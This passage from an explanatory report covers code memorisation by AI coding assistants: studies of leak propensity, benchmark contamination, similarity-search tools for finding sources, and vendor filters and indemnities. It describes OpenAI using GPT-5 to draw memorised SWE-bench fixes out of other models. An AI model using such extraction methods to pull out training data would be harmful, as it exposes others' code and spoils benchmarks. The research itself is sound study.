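Prompting a model with the start of a training document measures its capability, which is what it can reproduce when someone tries to extract training data. Its propensity is what it tends to reproduce without such an attempt. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) measured both in the same models.

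The study used three open models whose training data is public: Comma, a version of Comma trained further on Danish text, and OLMo 3 32B. Each model wrote thousands of passages of up to 256 tokens in response to several kinds of prompt, and a search tool compared every passage with the full training data. For the propensity tests, the researchers removed any prompt sentence that appeared in the training data. The table gives the share of outputs with a match of at least 50 tokens, as a range across the models and data sets.

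| What the model received | Outputs with a long match | Prompts with a long match in at least one of ten outputs |
|---|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% | 3.3–7.2% |
| A sentence from a source close to the training data | 1.4–2.8% | 10.7–16.2% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% | 21.1–35.9% |
| Nothing | 1.9–41.4% | Not applicable |

With ordinary sentences, long matches were several times rarer than with the start of a training document. To compare the two, Barmina and colleagues define a propensity score:

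propensity score = *p* ÷ (*p* + *c*)

Here *p* is the rate under a non-adversarial prompt and *c* is the rate when the model gets the start of a training document. A score of 0.5 means the two rates are equal. For long matches, the scores with ordinary sentences were between 0.04 and 0.22.

More surprisingly, OLMo 3 produced a long match in 41.4% of outputs generated without a prompt, against about 9% when it received the start of a training document, which gives a score of 0.82. The researchers inspected 100 of its most extensive matches and found that 72 were coding exercises or other code. These results agree with Ziegler's finding that Copilot recited most when a file was nearly empty, and suggest that much of the common text in OLMo 3's training data is code.

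The prompts in this study were English and Danish sentences, so its rates can't be applied directly to coding assistants. A plain request for a function resembles the study's ordinary sentences. Completion inside a file is sometimes closer to the capability test, because a file that began as a template or a copy of a public project already contains the start of a known document. The study also used base models, which have not had the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Barmina and colleagues warn that this training could raise or lower the propensity to repeat existing text.

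They also found that models given the start of a training document reproduced its next 50 tokens in only 1.0% to 2.2% of outputs. Most of the long matches came from other documents. Comparing each output only with the expected original, as Meeus and colleagues did, can therefore miss a good deal of copying.

### Benchmark fixes in frontier models

Companies do not publish the training data of the strongest commercial models, but some public code is almost certainly in it. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of programming ability, consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives the bug report and the code from before the repair, and has to fix the bug. The human-written fix, called the gold patch, is public.

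OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the SWE-bench Verified coding test. One reason was that OpenAI had audited 138 problems its o3 model often failed and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. The other was that models had been trained on the answers.

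To test whether GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash remembered the problems, OpenAI had GPT-5 question them about each one. GPT-5 could see the gold patch and had up to 15 turns to draw out what the other model remembered, changing its approach after each answer. For the strongest cases, another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced the gold patch or exact details of the problem description for at least some problems.

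GPT-5.2 received a problem's number and part of a sentence from a bug report about logins in Django, a framework for building websites. It wrote the two lines Django's developers had added, including a check for a missing password that the hint did not mention. OpenAI calls this the exact patch, but the model put the lines too early in the function, before the code that looks for the username under another name. Gemini 3 Flash received only the number of another Django problem and wrote the changed lines with their correct line numbers.

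Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and the four lines of code below it from the astronomy library Astropy. The fix had deleted those lines, so the model was reciting the library's earlier code. Each question in these cases named the project or the problem, so the answers do not show that a model could identify the source of its code without such a cue.

These examples show that leading models of early 2026 could recite specific code from well-known projects. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because GPT-5 was being used to extract the answers, and the passages are only a few lines long. OpenAI found one sign of recall during normal work. While GPT-5.2 was solving a Django problem, its reasoning included that a parameter called `edit_only` had probably been added around version 4.1. The hidden tests required this parameter, but the problem description did not explicitly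 mention it.

Recall also varied with the material. On SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, the same method found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete gold patch. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's problems were broken.

### Agents that write whole programs

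Coding agents write far more code per task than an autocomplete tool, often for a program that already exists in some form. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to rebuild three scientific software tools and checked how much of the result came from memory. The agents ran on Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T. They had twelve hours, no internet access, and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the tool. Two of the tools, ProteinMPNN and RFdiffusion3, have public code, and the third is closed-source. Nobody asked the agents to recite anything, so the test was closer to ordinary use than OpenAI's questioning.

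A language model searched the records of all 72 runs for details that the agents could not have found in the material they received. It classified 7 runs as showing clear evidence of recall and 17 as suggestive. Of these 24 runs, 17 involved ProteinMPNN, which dates from 2022 and is the oldest and most widely copied of the tools. Only 4 involved RFdiffusion3, which dates from September 2025.

These labels are rough. The judge flagged 14 runs in which the agent had the full paper and only 10 in which it had the abstract. Muthupandiyan and colleagues think some agents were using details from the paper, in which case the judge mislabeled those details as recalled. The judge also flagged three runs on the closed-source tool. That tool's code should not have been available for training, although a model could have learned about the tool from its published paper.

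The second check measured the share of an agent's Python tokens that fell in sequences of at least 25 tokens identical to the public implementation. For ProteinMPNN, Claude Opus 5 with only the abstract had the highest average, at 6.3%. Kimi K3 with the full paper averaged 2.7%, and every other combination averaged 1.9% or less. For RFdiffusion3, no agent run exceeded 0.3%.

So even when agents rebuilt a well-known program, most of the code they wrote did not match the original. The 6.3% average could still include whole functions, because it does not show how the matching tokens are distributed. A run of 25 tokens is also short enough to include ordinary calls to a common library. The check covered only the tool's own code, so it could not detect passages copied from other projects. It also could not detect functions the agents had reworded.

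## Finding the source by similarity search

When Muthupandiyan and colleagues checked the rebuilt scientific tools for copying, they knew which program to compare them with. But for most of an assistant's output, the source could be any of several hundred million public files. Searching them all for every suggestion would take far too long, so search tools build an index in advance. The copies they can find depend on what they put in the index.

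### Winnowing

Comparing hashes of whole files finds only identical files. To find a copied passage inside a longer file, a program can hash every short run of characters instead. This produces almost as many hashes as there are characters, so the program keeps only some of them as the file's fingerprint.

The hard part is choosing which hashes to keep. If the program keeps every tenth one, a single character added at the top of a file shifts all the positions, and the two versions may have no stored hash in common. Keeping each hash that is divisible by some fixed number avoids this problem but can leave long gaps. Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, in *Winnowing*, a paper from 2003, tried this on 500,000 web pages and found a stretch of nearly 30,000 characters without one stored hash. Their own method, winnowing, limits the gaps. It has four steps:

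1. Normalise the text by removing whatever should not affect the comparison, such as spaces and comments.
2. Hash every run of *k* consecutive characters.
3. Slide a window over the hashes, *w* at a time, and select the smallest hash in each window. If two are equally small, take the one further right.
4. Store each selected hash once, with its position.

The paper's example is the song lyric "A do run run run, a do run run", with *k* = 5 and *w* = 4. Without spaces, capitals and punctuation, it becomes `adorunrunrunadorunrun`. These 21 characters contain 17 five-character sequences, starting with `adoru`, `dorun` and `orunr`. Suppose the first eight hashes are 77, 74, 42, 17, 98, 50, 17 and 98, and the next four are 8, 88, 67 and 39. The last five sequences are the same as the first five, so their hashes are the same too.

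The first window holds 77, 74, 42 and 17, so the program selects 17. The next two windows contain the same 17 and add nothing. The fourth holds 17, 98, 50 and 17, and the program takes the 17 on the right. By the end it has stored five hashes: 17, 17, 8, 39 and 17.

With these settings, two texts that share eight consecutive characters must also share a stored hash. Eight characters contain four runs of five, whose hashes fill exactly one window. Both texts therefore contain the same window, and the program selects the same hash from it each time because the choice depends only on the hashes inside. For example, `adorunru` occurs twice in the lyric, and both times the program keeps 17 from the window 77, 74, 42 and 17. In general, a shared run of *w* + *k* − 1 characters fills one window. A shared run of seven characters has only three hashes, so every window also includes a hash from the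 surrounding text, which may be the smallest and be kept instead.

On random text, winnowing keeps about 2/(*w* + 1) of the hashes, or 40% in this example. A wider window saves space but misses more short matches. With *k* = 50 and *w* = 100, Schleimer and colleagues stored about 2% of the hashes from their web pages and were guaranteed to find shared runs of 149 characters. A larger *k* also excludes common phrases. They report a fairly sharp threshold for *k* for each type of document, below which many matches are obvious false alarms.

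Normalisation determines how well winnowing copes with renaming. If the program replaces every name with `V`, the library-fines function becomes:

`defV(V,V):V=0forVinV:V=V-V.VifV>0:V+=V*25returnV`

The parking version, a Type 2 clone, gives the same string with 40 instead of 25. This also makes many unrelated loops more alike, but Schleimer and colleagues found that raising *k* by one was enough to compensate. In a Type 3 clone, an inserted statement breaks only the runs that cross it. A Type 4 clone has different text throughout, so winnowing will usually miss it.

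MOSS, a plagiarism detector for programming courses, uses winnowing and lets teachers exclude code they handed out. A tool for coding assistants could likewise exclude licence texts and standard code, which would reduce the kind of false alarms that made up most of the matches in Ziegler's study.

To search a collection, the program looks up each of the query's hashes in an index that lists the files containing that hash. These lists grow with the collection. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) timed such searches and found that each query took about 11 times as long when the collection was ten times larger. That is fast enough for a class of students, but slow for a training set with billions of snippets.

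### Exact search over a whole training set

A suffix array lets a program search a huge text for an exact passage of any length. A suffix is the part of a text from some position to the end, and the array lists where each suffix starts, with the suffixes in alphabetical order. The string `aabaca` has six suffixes, which in order are `a`, `aabaca`, `abaca`, `aca`, `baca` and `ca`. With positions counted from zero, the array is 5, 0, 1, 3, 2, 4.

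All occurrences of a passage are next to each other in this list. The first four suffixes begin with `a`, for example, so the letter occurs four times. To find a passage, the program compares it with the suffix in the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain it, and repeats. A text of a trillion tokens takes about 40 steps, and doubling the text adds one more.

The main drawback of this kind of search is the storage it needs. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built suffix arrays for training sets with a total of 5 trillion tokens. Each token takes 7 bytes, two for the token and five for its entry in the array. Indexing a set of 1.4 trillion tokens took one machine about two days and 10 terabytes of disk space. Counting how often a passage occurs in the set then took less than 20 milliseconds on average. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*,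 compressed the index to 44% of the size of the text and indexed 46 terabytes of web pages. Compression slows the search, and a query of 1,000 characters took between 8 and 25 seconds.

The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the OLMo models together with their training data, uses infini-gram to show users where a model's words also occur in that data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how the tool handles a response:

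1. It finds the longest passages that occur word for word in the training data. For each position in the response, one search finds where the rest of the response would belong in the sorted list. The suffix with the longest matching beginning must be next to that place, so the tool does not have to try every possible length.
2. It keeps the passages that are least likely by chance, judged by multiplying the frequencies of their tokens. This favours long passages with rare words. The tool keeps one passage for every 20 tokens of the response.
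3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping passages, as well as excerpts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the user's request and the response.

The first three steps took about 4.5 seconds for responses averaging 458 tokens. The training data held 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents.

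OLMoTrace works less well for code than for prose because a matched passage can contain a line break or full stop only at its end. The tool therefore cannot show a copied twenty-line function as one long match, and the full stop in an expression such as `loan.due` may split even a single line in two. The tool instead shows a set of short matches, many of them with lines that appear in thousands of programs.

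Exact search also misses altered copies. If a model renames one variable, every match ends where the name occurs. Output with no exact match may still be copied, since a model can learn a passage from near-copies. A match does not show where the output came from, either. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as a cause of the response or as citations for it.

### Searching by embedding

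Vector search can find code that is similar without being identical. A neural network called an encoder turns each piece of code into a list of numbers, its embedding, and training teaches it to give similar pieces similar lists. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) ÷ (|*u*| × |*v*|)

Comparing the query with every stored embedding would again take time proportional to the collection's size. Vector databases avoid this by linking each embedding to some of its near neighbours in a network with several layers. A search starts in the top layer, which has few entries, and moves from neighbour to neighbour towards the query. It then continues in the fuller layers below. The number of steps grows roughly with the logarithm of the collection's size, as it does for a suffix array, but the search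 may miss the closest entry.

Storage grows in proportion to the number of snippets. An embedding of 1,024 numbers takes about 4 kilobytes at four bytes per number, so a billion snippets need about 4 terabytes, plus space for the links.

A vector search always returns the nearest entries, even if nothing in the collection is related to the query. It also doesn't identify a matching passage that a user could check. It is therefore better for listing candidates than for deciding whether one of them is a source.

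### Combining the two methods

Gurioli and colleagues use it this way in HybridSourceTracker. An encoder with 300 million parameters retrieves the 100 nearest snippets, and winnowing then ranks them. The second stage always compares 100 snippets, so it needs no more computation as the collection grows. Extrapolating from their timings, they expect the vector search to take less than a second even with billions of snippets.

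They drew 10 million snippets at random from The Stack v2 and reserved a tenth for testing. They trained the encoder on 60-token fragments, each paired with the complete snippet it came from. Each training step used 2,048 pairs and moved each fragment's embedding towards that of its own snippet and away from those of the other snippets. In half of the fragments, they replaced some frequent words with random strings to imitate a model that adapts names to the user's project.

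The main test searched a collection of 100,000 snippets for the sources of fragments of different lengths. The measure is mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 ÷ (position of the true source in the results). A score of 100% means the source always came first, and a score of 50% could mean it always came second. The last column shows how OLMoTrace's exact search did with renamed fragments.

| Fragment length in tokens | Average lines | Encoder alone | Winnowing alone | HybridSourceTracker | OLMoTrace |
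|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.5 | 5.5% | 20.4% | 10.5% | 26.1% |
| 15 | 2.2 | 21.9% | 46.0% | 35.0% | 31.4% |
| 30 | 3.7 | 53.8% | 68.3% | 68.9% | 39.2% |
| 60 | 6.5 | 81.2% | 84.2% | 89.6% | 44.3% |
| 120 | 11.4 | 90.5% | 91.3% | 95.4% | 53.4% |
| 240 | 19.4 | 96.2% | 95.4% | 98.2% | 59.1% |
| 480 | 30.6 | 98.8% | 97.8% | 99.3% | 67.3% |

For one or two lines of code, the combination does worse than winnowing alone, because the second stage cannot recover a source that the encoder left out of its 100 candidates. The two perform equally at 30 tokens, and the combination does better from 60 tokens, about the length Ziegler used to look for recitation. OLMoTrace does much worse on longer fragments, because each replaced name breaks a match and the remaining pieces occur in many files. Part of that gap may come from the test material, since about half of the fragments in the main test had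 not gone through the renaming program.

The advantage over winnowing is small, and the comparison may understate how well winnowing can perform. Gurioli and colleagues kept only 16 bits of each hash, which allows 65,536 values, so unrelated snippets will often share some by accident. Schleimer and colleagues used 64-bit hashes for their web pages to avoid such collisions. Gurioli and colleagues also ranked matches by dividing the number of shared hashes by the number that occur in either text, which gives a short fragment of a long file a low score. A seven-token fragment covers about 5% of its source on average, so even a perfect match would score only around 0.05. Dividing by the number of hashes in the fragment alone would avoid this.

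The test is also easier than real use. The renaming program could change only words longer than three characters that occurred more than twice in a fragment, and it replaced each with a probability of 20%, so it probably left most short fragments unchanged. Raising the probability to 60% lowered the average score only from 71.8% to 68.6%, but even then names that occurred once or twice stayed the same. At 480 tokens, 59% of the fragments contained the entire source, whereas an assistant may put a copied function in the middle of new code.

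Every fragment in the test also had a source in the collection. The scores therefore measure how well the system ranks a source that exists, but not how often it would offer a false one for code the model wrote itself. The researchers asked a language model to rate how similar the wrong results were to the query, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rose from 1.4 for the shortest fragments to 2.6 for the longest, compared with 3.5 to 4.9 for true sources. A rating of 2.6 is weak support for telling someone that their code may belong to a particular author, though the researchers argue that many wrong results would still be useful.

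The collection was also small. The Stack v2 has nearly 6,000 times as many entries. Accuracy fell as the researchers enlarged the collection from 1,000 snippets to 100,000, and they did not measure it at full scale, though they have good evidence that the search stays fast there.

Gurioli and colleagues limited their work to Type 1 and Type 2 clones because more heavily altered code may come from one source or many, leaving no single correct answer to test against. The commission function that OLMo-3-32B rewrote with a different structure is neither type, so the system does not cover it even though the model's training data is open. The system cannot be used for models with closed training data.

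### Searching the web when the training data is closed

Most commercial models fall into this category, and for them a tool can only search whatever is public. Bifolco, Annicchiarico and colleagues (2025) built *CodeGenLink*, an extension for GitHub Copilot that does this. It uses a language model with web search to find links related to the generated code. It then extracts the code from each page, compares it with the generated code and discards links whose similarity is below a threshold set by the user. The comparison can use a clone detector, a cosine measure of shared tokens, or both.

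The evaluation used 201 Java and Python tasks from CodeSearchNet and CoderEval. Two of the researchers judged whether each link was relevant. The table shows precision, the share of displayed links they judged relevant.

| Tasks and measure | Threshold 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeSearchNet, clone detector | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| CodeSearchNet, shared tokens | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
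| CoderEval, clone detector | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

A strict filter therefore shows few irrelevant links, but most tasks had no highly relevant link for it to find. The judges rated only 29 of the 278 links for the 101 CodeSearchNet tasks as highly relevant, and these belonged to 26 tasks. For the 100 CoderEval tasks, they rated 14 of 263 links as highly relevant, and these belonged to 11 tasks. The CodeSearchNet result is probably optimistic, because the researchers chose tasks for which an earlier study had already found a relevant link.

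Much of the code may have had no particular source, so the low numbers do not show that the search failed. Bifolco and colleagues could not measure recall, because nobody knows the true sources of Copilot's output. If CodeGenLink finds nothing, a user therefore learns little about whether the code is copied.

The extension also looks for a licence. For a GitHub link, it checks the repository's information and then its licence file. For some other sites, it applies the site's general licence, such as the Creative Commons licence for Stack Overflow posts. Otherwise, it searches the page for the names of licences. It found a licence for 44% of the links. Six of the 109 licences it gave for CodeSearchNet were wrong, as were 11 of the 131 for CoderEval, often because it mistook a web page's licence for that of the code on the page. A wrong licence can do more harm than a missing one, because a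 user who sees a licence has less reason to check.

Web search may also find a page that contains the same code because someone generated it with an assistant and posted it. This problem will grow as more published code comes from models. CodeGenLink cannot determine whether the page or the assistant's code came first, and Bifolco and colleagues list detecting AI-generated pages as future work.

### Why a match does not identify the origin

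Even a perfect match shows only one place where the code exists. Suppose a programmer publishes a function under the GPL, and someone copies it without the licence notice into a project with an MIT licence. Fifty other projects then copy it from there. A model trained on permissively licensed code learns the function from these copies, and a search of its training data can return only the copies, because the licence filter removed the original. A user who relies on the result will credit the wrong person and apply the wrong licence.

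This is a practical problem for HybridSourceTracker. Each file in The Stack v2 comes with an identifier from Software Heritage, an archive of public source code, and Gurioli and colleagues propose using it to find the file's original repository and authors. But for two thirds of the files found in several projects, the data set does not name the earliest known project, and Jahanshahi and Mockus found that the licence status differed in 37% of these cases. Only about 15% of the files occur in several projects, but models mostly recite code that has many copies, so the error rate for recited code is probably closer to two thirds than to the rate for the whole data set.

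Copied code can rarely be traced through recorded origins or declared dependencies. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (He, Mockus and colleagues, 2026) examined 690,500 cases of file copying and found that only 4.3% recorded a traceable origin. *Ensuring Open Source Integrity* looked at pairs of projects that shared at least ten files and classified 39% as at high risk of breaking a licence, often because one or both projects had no licence. In a sample of these high-risk pairs, only 2.43% had a declared dependency that would have revealed the connection.

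A project's licence might not apply to the copied file either. For example, the discussion platform Discourse includes an Apache-licensed file in its GPL-licensed repository, with no record of where the file came from. A tool that reads only the repository's licence would report the file as GPL, although its author released it on more permissive terms.

One remedy is to look for the earliest copy in a large archive such as World of Code. Taking the archive's own answer is not enough, because it usually points to the nearest copy, such as a mirror or a fork. He and colleagues therefore give each candidate project a score:

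score = 0.35 × name match + 0.25 × popularity + 0.20 × activity + 0.20 × known source + 0.50 × age

The name match compares the project's owner with the author of the change that introduced the file. Activity counts bug reports and proposed changes. "Known source" is 1 if the project is on a list of established originals and 0 otherwise. Age is the logarithm of how long the project had existed at the time of that change, or −1 if the project did not exist yet. The researchers set the weights by hand.

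One of them checked 502 results and found 89.5% correct. In 25 of the errors, the true source was missing from the archive. Another 11 came from wrong dates that made a copy look older than the original, and 12 from misleading popularity figures for quiet projects. Using popularity could favour a well-known project that copied a file over the little-known project where the file originated. This matters because *Beyond Dependencies* (2024) found that many widely reused files come from small and medium-sized projects.

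The method also works only for identical files. An assistant usually reproduces a function rather than a whole file, and the method misses any copy of the file in which a line outside that function has changed. A tool would have to find the function by winnowing or a similar method, trace every file that contains it, and compare the dates. Even then, it could identify only the earliest copy in its index. If the code first appeared in a book, a deleted repository or a company's private project, the tool would name someone who copied it.

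Search results are therefore more reliable when they list several possible sources than when they name only one. Uncertainty about which copy came first hardly matters if all the copies have the same author and licence, but if they don't, a tool that shows only the best match hides the difference from the user.

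## What product filters check and show

When GitHub Copilot's output matches public code, it can either list the matching files with any licences it finds or withhold the suggestion. GitHub introduced the second option, called Block, in June 2022. Later that year, in an announcement titled *Preview*, GitHub acknowledged that blocking "doesn't address all use cases" and promised to add references to the matching code. It began testing these references with a limited group of users in August 2023 (GitHub, 2023) and later released them to everyone.

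### How Copilot looks for a match

GitHub compares each suggestion and the code around it with an index of all public repositories on its site. A match has to be about 150 characters long, and differences in spacing do not matter. The library-fines function has only 115 characters without spaces, so an exact copy would probably be too short to count unless the neighbouring lines also matched.

The search has to be fast because an inline suggestion is useful only if it appears while the programmer is still typing. GitHub allows 10 to 20 milliseconds to search an index of billions of files. That leaves little time for a second, more careful comparison that can find altered copies.

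GitHub says less than 1% of Copilot's suggestions match public code. In Ziegler's 2021 trial, Copilot made about 1,100 suggestions per user per week, so a rate just under 1% would still mean about ten matches per user each week.

### Reading a log entry

To show what a reference looks like, GitHub uses FizzBuzz, a beginners' exercise in which a program counts upwards but replaces multiples of three with "Fizz" and multiples of five with "Buzz". In an editor made by JetBrains, accepting Copilot's solution produces a log entry with these parts:

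| Part of the entry | Content in GitHub's sample |
|---|---|
| When the user accepted the suggestion | 26 February 2025, 09:22 |
| Where the code went | `fizzbuzz.js`, line 1, column 10, near `fizzBuzz()` |
| First match | `NOASSERTION`, and a link to a file in a repository called `todos` |
| Second match | `GPL-3.0`, and a link to a file in a repository called `algocasts` |

`NOASSERTION` means that Copilot found no licence for the matching code. (The log in Visual Studio Code shows "unknown" instead.) Unlicensed code may give the user fewer rights than the second match, which at least permits reuse under the GPL, but a user could easily take `NOASSERTION` to mean that the code is free to use. The author may also have stated a licence somewhere that Copilot missed. The link leads to the version of the file that matched, where the user can look for a notice.

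The second match does not mean the user's program must be under the GPL. Many people have solved FizzBuzz in nearly the same way, and GitHub recommends the exercise for testing the feature because the usual solution is almost certain to match something. The log entry looks the same whether Copilot has reproduced one person's work or written what any programmer would write, so the user has to work out which happened.

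Copilot takes the licence from the repository, so it can mislabel a file from another project, such as the Apache-licensed file in Discourse's GPL repository. In 2022 GitHub planned to let developers sort matches by the date the code was added, which would have helped them find the earliest copy. The current documentation doesn't describe this option.

### What the check leaves out

GitHub refreshes the index only every few months, so Copilot can miss recent code and code deleted before the last refresh, and it may link to a file that no longer exists. The index contains only public code on GitHub. If a function first appeared on another site, Copilot can at most link to a copy on GitHub.

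Copilot provides references for inline suggestions, which appear at the cursor as the user types, only after the user accepts them. It does not check code that the user wrote or suggestions that the user has altered. The references are easy to miss. In Visual Studio Code, the user has to select their log from a menu in the output panel, and in JetBrains editors, the user has to open a general log file and search for "Public Code References". Copilot Chat makes the references more visible by ending its answer with a line that links to the matches.

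### A near copy with blocking switched on

Exact matching misses near copies. In 2022, Tim Davis, a professor of computer science at Texas A&M University, wrote on Twitter that Copilot "emits large chunks of my copyrighted code" without attribution or a licence. Davis had set Copilot to block suggestions that matched public code. As DevClass reported, he typed a comment asking for a sparse matrix transpose (swapping the rows and columns of a matrix that is mostly zeros), and Copilot's top suggestion closely resembled code he had published on GitHub under the LGPL, including the wording of comments. Another developer got similar results, so Copilot was not offering the code just because Davis was asking.

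Alex Graveley, the GitHub engineer who invented Copilot, replied that the suggestion was "Similar, but different" and called this "really a tough problem".

Graveley's reply may explain why the filter let the code through, but it does not answer the complaint. Small differences are weak evidence that the code is independent, and the shared comments suggest copying, since they are one of the features in Xu and colleagues' standard. GitHub also said at the time that the filter would hide any "match or near match", so Davis had reason to expect it to work here. The case involves one function and a model long out of use, so it can't show how often the filter failed.

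Programmers who later sued GitHub made the same criticism, alleging in their complaint, which HackerNoon reprinted, that the filter checks only for verbatim excerpts and does nothing to stop modified copies. A filter of this kind is even less able to catch functional memorization, where only the behaviour matches.

### When an agent writes whole files

Copilot also includes a coding agent that works without a programmer watching. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) announced in February that if the agent's code matches a public repository, the session log will highlight the passage and link to the original. The agent does not support Block, so even if an organisation has chosen that setting, the agent still delivers the matching code and only marks it in the log. GitHub also notes in its list of policies that some Copilot products support only "annotate mode",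 which labels matches but does not withhold them. An organisation that chose Block to keep public code out of its products may therefore receive such code from the agent without realising it.

A programmer at the keyboard accepts each inline suggestion, and the log entry records the line where the code went. Nobody accepts an agent's code passage by passage, and a reviewer is more likely to read the finished changes than the session log, a separate record of how the agent worked. GitHub describes no step that copies the reference from the log into the project's files. For MIT-licensed code, someone would have to open the log, follow the link, find the copyright notice and add it by hand. If nobody does this before the product ships, its recipients get the code without the notice the licence requires, even though Copilot found the source.

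### Amazon and Google

Amazon offers a similar feature in two products. The first is Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant from AWS, its cloud computing business. According to AWS's *Using code references*, the assistant's log in Visual Studio shows where the user accepted a suggestion, the licence, the referenced source code and the fragment that matches it. References are on by default in most editors. In some editors, an administrator can exclude suggestions with references for a whole organisation, and developers cannot reverse this. Amazon Q always omits such suggestions in Lambda, a service for running small programs, because it does not support references there.

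AWS describes a reference as information about "the source Amazon Q used to generate a recommendation". A similarity search cannot establish that Amazon Q used a particular source, so AWS's other description, that a suggestion "may be similar to publicly available code", is more accurate.

The second product is Kiro, a newer programming tool built around agents. According to Kiro's *Code references*, last updated in August 2026, references are off by default. The setting's name, "Allow Kiro to generate code with references", suggests that Kiro withholds matching code by default. But it might remove only the notice, in which case users would receive the same code without knowing that it had a source. Kiro's documentation doesn't specify which happens.

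Google's Gemini Code Assist provides a citation when it "directly quotes at length" from another source, and may add the licence if the source is a code repository. Google's *How Gemini Code Assist works* does not define "at length". The tool can cite web pages as well as repositories, so its citations could cover code from a tutorial or a forum, which Copilot's index leaves out. A setting in Visual Studio Code blocks suggestions that match cited sources.

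Gemini's chat also lists the files from the user's project that it used as context. The list could help users trace code that an assistant copies from its input, but it shows only which files Gemini received, not which lines it copied.

| Product | What counts as a match | Where the reference appears | Can the user have matches withheld? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot in an editor | About 150 characters of public GitHub code | A log, or with the chat answer | Yes |
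| Copilot coding agent | Code that matches a public GitHub repository | The session log | No |
| Amazon Q Developer | Code similar to public code | A reference log | Yes |
| Kiro | Code similar to public code | A log in the output tab | Apparently the default |
| Gemini Code Assist | A direct quotation "at length" | A citation with the output | Yes, in Visual Studio Code |

Only GitHub gives a length and no vendor gives an error rate, so these descriptions do not show which product catches the most copying.

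These features belong to particular products, so someone who uses Claude Code, Codex or Cursor on its own cannot assume that an equivalent check is running. The makers of other tools can add one, because GitHub offers its matching service to outside developers through Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety.

### Which indemnities depend on the filter

GitHub and Microsoft both offer Copilot customers an indemnity, a promise to defend them if someone sues them over the assistant's output, and both connect it to the filter. Under an earlier version of Microsoft's *GitHub Offerings* terms, the company did not have to defend a customer who had not set the filter to Block. This gave customers a legal reason to choose Block, which provides no information about sources.

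Microsoft has since relaxed this condition. Its *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* lets customers either use Block or allow matches and comply with the licences that Copilot cites. Customers who ask Microsoft to defend them must show that they met the condition, so a company that allows matches should keep a record of the references it received and what it did about them.

The second option is hard to apply to a log entry like the one for FizzBuzz. The entry lists the GPL for one match and no licence for the other, and Microsoft's conditions do not cover what a customer should do when the licence information differs between matches or when there is no licence to comply with. A cautious company might delete the code, even though probably nobody has a valid claim to it.

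The conditions also do not cover the coding agent, which does not apply the filter setting. A customer who has set the filter to Block, as Microsoft requires, may therefore still receive matching code. The safest course is to read the session logs and comply with any licence listed in them.

Microsoft sets similar conditions for companies that build their own code-generating products on its Azure OpenAI Service. They must switch on a filter that detects protected code, and if the filter only labels matches, they must comply with the cited licences. They must also instruct the model to avoid copyright infringement, test whether the product reproduces other people's material, and keep a report of the results. Some companies run the filter asynchronously, so it may flag code only after the product has delivered it. Microsoft covers code flagged this way only if the customer complies with the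 cited licence.

The terms also depend on who sold the product. Microsoft's agreement covers customers who buy from Microsoft. For those who buy directly from GitHub, GitHub's *Customer Terms* list a new document on generative AI. The old Copilot terms cover only customers who took out a licence before 5 March 2026.

Even a customer who meets the filter condition may have little protection. Sharma, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *DevLicOps*, a guide to licensing risks for IT managers, found that almost all the indemnities they read excluded output that the customer had modified or combined with other companies' products. Programmers routinely do both. If the infringement results from what the customer typed, the customer may have to indemnify the vendor. Sharma and colleagues report that lawyers are unsure how the indemnities would work in practice, and conclude that most firms may do best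 to assume they have no protection.

A programmer who edits a suggestion can lose both safeguards, because Copilot doesn't check altered suggestions and the indemnity may not cover them. But the licence on a copied function still applies after a few lines are changed.

### Blocking or labelling

In Block mode, Copilot withholds the matching suggestion and generates no references, so the user never finds out that someone else had already published that code. With labelling, the user can read the original, check its licence and decide what to do. GitHub's 2022 announcement listed several options: adding the original project as a dependency, giving attribution, or writing the code another way. Adding a dependency can be the best option because the user's project then gets later corrections to the original and has a record of where the code came from.

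Blocking has practical advantages, though. It requires no attention from the user, while a label is useful only if someone reads it and understands the licence. A company that could never accept the GPL's conditions gains little from correctly labelled GPL code. Blocking also spares users the many references to code like FizzBuzz, although it does so by withholding ordinary suggestions.

Blocking removes the copies that are easiest to credit. When a long passage matches exactly, Copilot can link to the match, and the user can check it in seconds. A near copy like the one Davis reported passes the filter and arrives without a reference. With blocking on, the copied code that still reaches the user is mostly code whose source Copilot has not found. A user who takes the setting as a guarantee may be less likely to check that code than someone who sometimes sees references. Labelling misses the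 same near copies but gives the user the references Copilot can provide.

The programmers suing GitHub allege that Copilot at first sometimes wrote out licence texts and copyright notices, not always correctly, and that GitHub then altered it to stop. A false notice credits the wrong person, so there was good reason to remove it. But if the allegation is right, the change also removed correct notices, and for the next two years GitHub gave users no references to replace them.

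A product could also combine the two approaches by withholding the matching code and linking to the original. The user would get no unlicensed copy and could check the original's license terms. GitHub's documentation doesn't describe such a mode.

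## What a model knows and says about its sources

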